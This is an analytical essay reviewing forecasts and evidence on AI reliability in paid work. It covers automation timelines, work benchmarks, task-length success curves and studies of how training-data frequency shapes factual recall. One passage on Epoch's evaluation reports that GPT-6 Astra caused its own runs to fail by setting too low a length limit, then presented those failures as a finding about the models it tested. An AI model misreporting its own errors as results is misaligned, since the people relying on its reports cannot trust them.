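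Patel reaches a similar conclusion, expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons are that AI has progressed quickly in mathematics and that AI research resembles mathematics, in that a company can test whether an idea works. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The essay treats silly mistakes mainly as a past problem, in the remark about four-digit addition. Patel takes other weaknesses seriously, especially that models learn poorly on the job, but that is a general limitation rather than an occasional slip.

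In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a chance of around 20 percent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil traces the disagreement with those who expect it sooner to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient without more computing power or new real-world data, and doubts that the evidence for such a feedback loop is strong enough. These doubts are about the speed of research, so someone could share them and still expect AI to stop making silly mistakes by 2028.

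Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, said that many limitations of current systems would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated AI research. The fast forecasts mostly rely on this assumption instead of analysing rare-case failures. AI research has unusually good automatic tests, so automating it wouldn't by itself show that AI could handle mortgages or refunds without supervision. A sceptic could accept the 2027 date for automating AI research and still dispute the date for automating all white-collar work.

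Reliability plays a slightly larger role in forecasts about employment. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years with Goldman Sachs's expectation of a rise of about half a percentage point. It attributes the gap to disagreements about how capable AI will become and how quickly businesses will adopt it. It treats reliability as part of adoption, since reliability takes time to establish before organisations trust AI with sensitive tasks. On that account, errors affect when a job changes, and a forecaster would learn more from how long employers take to trust a system than from a list of questions it gets wrong.

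## The case for testing paid work directly

The third view is that both sides are looking at the wrong evidence. Sceptics point to miscounted coffee mugs and optimists to the Riemann hypothesis, but neither group has shown that results on such problems predict how well a model would do a claims clerk's job. Until someone shows this, people who take the third view would rather give models real work and see whether the person paying would accept the result.

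### Why work-like tests can mislead

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho argues that even tests that resemble work can be a poor guide to AI's economic effects. Ho's main example is GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, on which experts compare a model's output with a professional's. Models matched the professionals soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Ho's explanation is that tests have to be quick to run and mark, which limits them to tidy tasks, and that success on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones.

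But the small economic effects are weak evidence for this. GPT-5.2, which Ho credits with matching the professionals, was about two months old at the time, and few companies reorganise that fast.

Lee (2026), in *Position*, adds that the link between test scores and performance at work can change quickly, for instance when developers give models new tools. Lee wants people who know an occupation to decide what counts as a realistic task, an acceptable result and a serious failure. Lee also wants tests to record what kinds of errors a system makes and how much oversight it needs.

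Tests of realistic work disagree with one another, too. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them:

| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
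| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

In the same month, a forecaster could have cited one test to argue that AI could do most professional tasks and another to argue that it could do almost none. Some of the gap arises because models are worse with pictures and video than with text. APEX-Agents also mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham think that even top marks on all three tests wouldn't show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the model gets one clear set of instructions and never has to find out what a client really wants.

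### What experienced workers would accept

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech took a broader approach in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They had workers rate how well models did tasks from the workers' own occupations, and collected more than 60,000 ratings.

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4 identified 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time, and the results so far cover 6,648 of these. GPT-5 turned each task into specific examples of about 150 words, which had to include all the information needed. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. Each rater had at least six months' experience in the occupation, confirmed that the example was realistic,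 and rated five models' answers to it. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

The ratings ran from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the answer. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, though it only just met the requirements. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all models and tasks, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

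The 60 percent is an estimate of automation potential only for tasks that someone can describe completely in writing and that GPT-4 classified as suitable. The raters saw no answers by people, so the study doesn't show how often a human colleague would have scored a 7. An answer that scored 6 may have just needed a few sentences rewritten, without containing any silly mistake.

### Short tasks fail often too

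The raters estimated how long each task would take a person. Mertens and colleagues used these estimates to fit a curve for p, the chance that an answer scores at least 7:

logit(p) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(T)

T is the time in minutes, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). For a one-hour task, log10(60) is about 1.78, so the right-hand side is 0.54. The odds of success are e^0.54, or about 1.72 to 1, a 63 percent chance.

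The middle column of this table gives the curve's results for other task lengths. The last column shows what a much steeper curve would give if it passed through the same point for the median task of 2.75 hours.

| Time a person needs | Fitted curve (slope −0.27) | Steeper curve (slope −1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 73% | 94% |
| 6 minutes | 69% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 71% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 60% |
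| 10 hours | 57% | 45% |
| 5 days (120 hours) | 49% | 21% |

Only about one task in 100 took less than six minutes, so the one-minute figure is at the edge of the data. But models failed on roughly three in ten tasks that take a person about six minutes, so a forecaster can find AI failing at quick tasks without using trick questions.

Models did better on long tasks than we might expect if errors simply built up. If a model had the same chance of ruining a task in every minute and got through six minutes 69 percent of the time, it would get through an hour, which is ten such stretches in a row, less than 3 percent of the time (0.69^10). The fitted curve gives 63 percent for one-hour tasks.

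The flat curve shows that a task's length is a weak predictor of whether a model will succeed. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, the study found no statistically significant link between length and success. The field of work mattered about as much as length. Success rates ran from 50 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. If "easy" means quick, the curve largely contradicts the common assumption that AI will take over easy work first and harder work later. "Easy" could also mean that most people find the task simple, however long it takes, and the curve doesn't test that.

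### Why METR's curve is steeper

The steeper slope in the table comes from Mertens and colleagues' re-analysis of METR's data, which mostly cover software and research tasks. Workers would experience the two slopes differently. If a new model does as well on ten-hour tasks as the old one did on one-hour tasks, its success rate on tasks the old model completed half the time would be 75 percent on METR's slope, but only 57 percent on the flatter one. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern a crashing wave, because AI goes from useless to reliable on a narrow band of tasks, and the second a rising tide, because it gets a little better at everything.

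Several explanations don't seem to account for the difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope (−0.99). The raters' time estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 in the typical case to make a curve like METR's look this flat. Careless rating is also an unlikely explanation, since the slope was −0.27 both among raters who passed all four attention checks and among those who failed one.

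Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more, because METR's problems tend to have definite right answers and theirs are open-ended. That is plausible, but the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their data was nearly as flat (−0.29), so occupation alone can't explain the flat slope.

The format of the answers may also be partly responsible. A rater might report that a task takes five days and then judge a 700-word answer that summarises the result, even though the AI hasn't done five days' work. This would make long tasks look easier for AI than they are.

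### How fast success is rising

Newer models did better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. The slope was −0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones. For the best models of each period, the researchers estimated

logit(p) = 0.44 + 0.41 × R − 0.31 × log10(T),

where R is the number of years from January 2023 to the model's release. For a task that takes a person 90 minutes, this gives a success rate of 59 percent in April 2024 and 71 percent in August 2025.

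The study also reports that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. But success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that each doubling adds only about two percentage points to the success rate on any particular task, and the researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates. Long tasks therefore don't lag far behind short ones. According to the formula, five-day tasks reach any given success rate about 2.3 years after six-minute tasks do.

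If models keep improving at the pace of 2024 and 2025 and the curve keeps its shape, by 2030 they would complete most of these tasks to the minimum standard 88 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the task's length. Their work would be better than an average person's 78 to 91 percent of the time. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound, since growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow.

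Even on that schedule, failures would remain common for some time. The formula gives a 94 percent success rate for a 90-minute task in January 2030, or about one failure in 16. Extended further, it reaches 99 percent in 2034 and 99.9 percent in 2040, because a tenfold cut in failures takes about 5.6 years near the top of the curve. But the study has no data near 99 percent, and a curve with a slightly different shape could move those dates by years.

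### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

Answering a self-contained question in writing is still different from doing a job. Ho went further in the February essay by giving AI agents three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get a usable result, but all three attempts failed.

- **Building a web page for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions differed from the real model's. Ho gave even odds that AI would succeed by late 2027.
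- **Writing an article from supplied data.** After about 40 comments from Ho, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. Ho gave even odds for around the end of 2028.
- **Publishing a finished article.** This means copying it from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho gave even odds for mid-2028.

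Silly mistakes still matter in tests of real work, since inventing footnotes is as silly as miscounting mugs. But these tests also show the consequences of such mistakes, which in this case is that someone at Epoch still has to publish the articles. Ho also warns against assuming that a job consists of the tasks one happens to list. For example, once AI can write good questions for a podcast, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

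By October, Epoch had turned this into a regular evaluation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five categories of Epoch's work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standards for human staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

This doesn't mean that AI could do 65 percent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, and the requirements that models met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on text length that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader would have needed to know the subject fairly well to notice the mistake.

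Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates it. The score therefore omits the clearest evidence of automation in the exercise. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay at 65 percent for years while the staff hand over more of their work to AI.

### Freelance projects and everyday errands

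The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that somebody has already paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median time of 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

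That multiplies the odds of success by about seven, whereas the trend in the MIT study multiplies them by about 1.5 a year. Some of the difference comes from the test setup, which gave the newer models better software, bigger budgets and a second agent to criticise their work. But the result makes it harder to regard the MIT projection as an upper bound.

The index supports the MIT study on task length. Models succeeded about as often or slightly more often on projects that took people longer, even though they had to deliver finished files instead of short written answers. They could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

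Few of the failures looked like rare slips. In the launch analysis, 46 percent of failed projects were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete. A forecaster who tracked only odd mistakes on easy questions would have missed the main reasons clients would reject the work.

The index also bears on whether employers can use one model to check another. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the model is malformed, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

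ShellBench covers more routine work, such as reconciling receipts or finding the latest version of a document. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes 100 tasks, most of which involve a large number of files, some out of date or contradictory. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed the task in 62.5 percent of attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1 percent of tasks (pass@3) and all three times on 48.8 percent (pass^3).

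These figures show how much of the failure is intermittent. If the model had the same 62.5 percent chance of success on every task, pass@3 would be 95 percent and pass^3 would be 24 percent. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, both would be 62.5 percent. The real figures lie in between because the model got about half the tasks right every time, a quarter wrong every time, and the remaining quarter right on only some attempts. Inconsistent marking may explain some of that last quarter, since a judge marked each attempt only once.

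Pass rates also depend on what the test requires. In a task about choosing a restaurant for a group dinner, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right one, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. An accountant would want those references, but a group of friends going to dinner probably wouldn't. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 91 percent instead of 29 percent.

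Buying different agent software wouldn't have helped much. Ewington-Pitsos (2026) found in *ShellBench* that average success ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent across five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it. These were general-purpose products, so the result is weak evidence about a system that an employer builds around one task, with its own checks.

### Do easy questions predict success at work?

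None of these studies compares how reliably models answer easy questions with how well they do at work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They used a language model to write 50 work questions for each of 43 occupations. Scores on these questions had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and in most comparisons they predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general tests of ability did. The researchers estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's cost more than $500,000.

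So a cheap test can partly replace an expensive one. But Wan and colleagues used ordinary work requests, not easy questions that models sometimes get wrong, and GDPval is only a test.

A good study of this question would give the same models, with the same tools, both new easy questions and real work. The easy questions would be chosen without regard to whether models fail them, with separate scores for rare facts, unusual variants and consistency across attempts. People who would have to use the work would judge it. The leading models already get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions right, so accuracy on a single attempt probably wouldn't separate them. Requiring a model to get all four questions in a related family right would leave more room for differences.

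The biggest difficulty is that newer models tend to be better at everything. Easy questions and work could then rise together even if neither helped to predict the other. Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what each shares with a third. If e is the easy-question score, w the work score and g a measure of general ability, it is

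(r_ew − r_eg × r_wg) / √((1 − r_eg²)(1 − r_wg²)),

where r_ew is the ordinary correlation between e and w, and so on. Suppose that easy questions correlate 0.80 with work and 0.85 with general ability, and that general ability correlates 0.90 with work. The partial correlation is then only 0.15. An impressive-looking 0.80 would have been almost entirely a matter of better models being better.

There may be too few models to detect an effect that small. With the 12 models in ShellBench, even an ordinary correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and with the 41 in the MIT study it would have to be about 0.31. Models from the same company also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

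Researchers could learn more by matching easy questions to particular tasks. For example, reconciling a folder of receipts requires reading dates and noticing duplicates. Researchers could test each step separately and see whether models that make mistakes on these steps fail the whole task more often than equally capable models that don't. With 100 tasks and 12 models, that would give 1,200 comparisons instead of 12, though not all would be independent.

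A forecaster would also want to know whether the relationship holds for future models. Researchers could estimate it from models released before a cutoff date, then predict how later models will do at work, once with the easy-question scores and once without. Lee recommends repeatedly judging forecasts about AI and work with measures such as the Brier score, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If including the easy-question scores doesn't reduce that difference, forecasters can leave them out.

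## How strongly accuracy follows frequency in training data

If models fail mainly on things their training text seldom mentions, a forecaster could predict many failures by counting mentions, without testing a model. For facts, these counts predict average accuracy fairly well, but they predict poorly whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. For procedures such as multiplying numbers or decoding a cipher, the link between frequency and accuracy used to be strong but has weakened in models that reason before they answer.

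### Counting documents about Dante

Much of the later work builds on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). For a question such as what city the poet Dante was born in, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, because a model has to connect the two to answer. They used entity linking, in which a program works out which person, place or thing each name refers to, because a simple word search would also have found people called Florence. Running the program on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

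A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained only some relevant information, and 40 percent contained nothing useful. Simpler counts were still worse predictors of accuracy. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not correlate with accuracy.

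The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when it contained about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but about as badly as the first on questions that had few.

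This is good evidence that models learn facts from the documents that mention them, but it only partly tests the effect of frequency. Because the researchers deleted every document relevant to a question, the result shows that a model has trouble recalling facts missing from its training text. Cutting the number of relevant documents from 10,000 to 1,000 would have better tested whether repetition matters.

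Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its parameter count (R² = 0.98). Extending the line, they concluded that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model.

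I wouldn't put much weight on that number.

The largest BLOOM model is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so the trend line extends far beyond the data. The comparison also favors the people, who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the models answered without it.

Two other early studies used simpler measures of popularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The correlation between popularity and a right answer was about 0.1 for a small model and 0.4 for GPT-3. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divided subjects into three groups, each accounting for a third of total popularity. GPT-4 answered 40.3 percent of questions correctly for the most popular group, 33.4 percent for the middle one and 19.0 percent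 for the least popular. When popularity is measured by votes on the film site IMDb, the least popular group includes more than 99.9 percent of titles.

A correlation of 0.4 means that popularity accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in which questions a model gets right. Similarly, BLOOM answered a quarter of questions correctly when there were ten relevant training documents, and still missed over 40 percent when there were 10,000. Frequency is therefore useful for estimating an error rate over thousands of questions, but not for deciding whether to trust one answer.

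### A formula for recall

*Predictable Confabulations*, from May 2026, combines frequency and model size in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. References are convenient for testing because a program can check whether they exist. The broadest topic, energy, had 8.6 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, and the narrowest, school dropout prevention in rural areas, had 32.

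The models produced 8,913 references. A service called SourceVerify looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier with the catalogues. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it, so a reference with only the year wrong scored 0.70 out of 1. A language model then scored whether the reference was on topic, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to measure quality.

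Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4 percent of 301 ratings. It never passed a reference that the reviewers considered fake, and in all 17 disagreements it failed to confirm a real paper. One of the paper's authors co-founded the service, but the other four carried out this check.

For the main analysis, the researchers used 16 models of known size that apply all their parameters to every token. The best fit was

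quality = σ(1.48 × log10(P) + 0.46 × log10(S) − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives these values for three of the topics:

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
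| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The formula explains 60 percent of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3, without extended reasoning, had 0.05.

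The curve is nearly straight in the middle of its range, so straight-line fits can be used there to compare the effects of model size and topic size. In these fits, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 0.224 to quality in the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in topic size adds 0.080 across all families. A topic 1,000 times rarer is three tenfold steps down, which lowers quality by 3 × 0.080 = 0.24. Making up that loss takes 0.24/0.224 = 1.07 tenfold steps in parameters, or a model about 12 times as large. The constants in the S-shaped formula give about nine times.

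Quality rose with topic size in 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.02 for the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it got most references right on topics of almost any size. But it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, the rarest topic, so a strong model can do badly on the rarest topic even when its overall correlation is near zero.

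### How rare facts could get lost in a network

The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart. It works as follows:

1. The network represents each concept as a direction in a space with N dimensions. With N concepts or fewer, every direction could be at right angles to all the others, and none would interfere.
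2. Training text contains far more concepts than that, so the directions overlap. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million.
3. When the network retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others. This interference forms a noise floor.
4. Each mention in the training text strengthens a concept's signal. The model recalls the concept if its signal is stronger than the noise.

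A fact with a signal strength of 0.005 would be lost in the noise in a network with 10,000 dimensions but detectable in one with a million. More mentions in the training data could also make it detectable, by strengthening the signal instead of reducing the noise.

Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of how many more facts a larger model should recall. In OpenAlex, a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.23. If signal strength is proportional to frequency, and usable dimensions are proportional to the parameter count P, the number of recalled concepts grows as P^(1/(2 × 1.23)), or about P^0.41. A model with ten times as many parameters would recall about two and a half times as many concepts.

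The data can't separately test those two assumptions or a third, that the frequency of individual concepts follows a power of the number of works on their topic. The researchers could observe only the combined effect, so an error in one assumption could hide an error in another. They chose the S-shaped curve partly because it conveniently keeps quality between 0 and 1. Other mechanisms could produce much the same curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for superposition in particular.

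### Could something other than frequency explain it?

Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant text did best on questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers suspect that such questions ask for simpler facts and that the Wikipedia pages are shorter. Models showed the same pattern when the prompt included the right paragraph, so their difficulty with rare facts lies mostly in remembering them, not in harder questions.

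Rare names may also be harder to learn because, as Badhe and colleagues point out, tokenizers break them into many pieces. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) found that models were worse at producing names with several tokens per word than names with one token per word, but that further splitting made no clear difference. A name's frequency predicted its difficulty better than its tokenization did.

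The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that varied how often countries were mentioned in the training text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country mentioned more often, which here would be France. Later they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally they learned to compare the areas. When the researchers evened out the mentions, the early preference for common names became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner.

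These models had only 163 million parameters, and choosing between two countries is easier than recalling a fact unprompted. But OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order, though not every phase appeared in every task. The small models trained on text with natural frequencies kept some of their bias towards common names late in training.

*Predictable Confabulations* uses a more doubtful measure of frequency, the number of works on a topic. A topic with more works has more distinct facts, and writers may also repeat its main facts more often. The researchers acknowledge that the count doesn't separate these two effects. The test also favours large topics, because a model could cite any works on the topic. For energy, it could cite any ten of 8.6 million works, but for rural dropout prevention, ten would be nearly a third of the works OpenAlex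 listed. A model could therefore do worse on the smaller topic even if its training text mentioned every work equally often.

Citation counts partly address this objection. The real papers recalled by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that other writers' citations help a model learn a paper, since a larger model should then be able to recall less-cited papers.

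Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured frequency more directly in *LMEnt*. They trained models on Wikipedia after labelling whom or what each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. Their models correctly answered 66 percent of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but 7.4 percent of PopQA questions overall. Even so, during training the largest model learned 8 percent of the facts with ten or fewer mentions and forgot roughly 5 percent of those with more than 1,000.

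Few forecasters have labelled training text, but search hit counts are a reasonable substitute. Deshmukh and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.96 between a name's number of search hits and its frequency in each of four large training collections.

Accuracy on a fact can also depend on how often similar facts appear in the training data. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a much better-known novel with the same title. An obscure fact that resembles a famous one may be more error-prone than an equally obscure fact that doesn't, and counting only mentions of the fact itself wouldn't reveal the difference.

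### Stored facts that models can't retrieve

In the newest models, many failures on rare facts may be failures to retrieve facts the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it supply the missing name or date. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions about it without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

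GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure. Without extended reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 points for recall.

When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. A model that missed 30 percent of facts at first would then miss 10 to 18 percent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning let models recall facts that they didn't recall in repeated attempts without reasoning, and that weaker models gained the most.

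These results fit the interference account fairly well, since a signal too weak for a short question might be strong enough when the surrounding text provides more clues. They fit less well with the idea that later training overwrites most rare facts. However, Wikipedia is a popular source of training text, so even its obscure pages are probably better represented than a remark on a little-read website. The study therefore doesn't show how much truly rare material models have stored.

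### Multiplication, ciphers and Pig Latin

A model has to memorise Dante's birthplace, but it could learn a method for multiplication. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with public training text, had learned one. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50 and counted how often the first number appeared in its training text.

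With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the tenth of the numbers most common in its training text than for the least common tenth. It was more than 20 points more accurate at multiplying 24 than 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in that text.

Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common and easy to multiply. The gap was also much smaller for addition (17 points), and it almost vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. But *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists the shortage of long and unusual numbers in training text as a cause of arithmetic errors.

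*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) controlled for difficulty better by comparing tasks that need nearly the same steps. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, but neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31.

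The apocalypse sentence is fluent, ordinary English, which points to a second effect. A model does better when the right answer is itself likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

| Task | Model | What varied | Accuracy on the rare or unlikely version | Accuracy on the common or likely version |
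|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | GPT-4 | Variant of Pig Latin | 23% | 42% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | Likelihood of the answer | 53% | 97% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | GPT-4 | Likelihood of the answer | 13% | 51% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | o1-preview | Likelihood of the answer | 47% | 92% |

On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare variants of a task, but it did better on the common variants when the tasks were made harder. For example, when all the words began with the letter i, it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used more tokens on some rare variants even when it got them right. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but using the second letters took far more reasoning. On easy tasks, rarity mostly no longer caused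 wrong answers but made correct ones slower and more expensive.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) suggests that some of the remaining errors occur because models don't find the right procedure. Its method generates explicit instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. On shift ciphers, this helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions covered what to do at the end of the alphabet. It also improved the results of weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. An employer can add similar instructions for an unusual form or calculation, as long as somebody knows in advance that it is unusual.

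### When common facts cause the errors

Much of what an office worker needs to know, such as the company's refund policy or what a customer said last week, appears nowhere in a model's training text. An employer can put this information in the prompt, so the model can answer questions it would always get wrong if accuracy depended only on how often a fact appeared in training. However, the model may still answer with something it learned in training instead of the information in the prompt.

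Gottesman and colleagues gave a model false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it about the same fact. The model was most likely to accept the false statement when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in its training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 31 models, which were more likely to give the memorised answer when the fact was about something common.

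Ignoring the prompt is sensible if it says that Rome is the capital of France, but not if it states a company's own unusual rule. If a shop allows 17 days for returns, its assistant might sometimes tell customers 30, because so many other shops allow 30. None of these studies tested return policies, so how often this would happen is unknown. But a forecaster who looked only for rare facts would miss the risk, because the error would come from a rule that is common in the training text.

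## Whether larger models become reliable on rare facts

Larger models recall more rare facts than smaller ones, but so far all of them have missed some even rarer facts. The most detailed evidence comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested 201 models on questions ranging from the capital of Norway to the location of an obscure hill. For work, recall may matter less than whether a model can look a fact up and whether it indicates when it can't answer.

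### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li divided 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. The harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and computer scientists' publication records.

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that no landmark could answer. Li later removed 89 questions that had ambiguous names or wrong reference answers and rescored every model on the rest.

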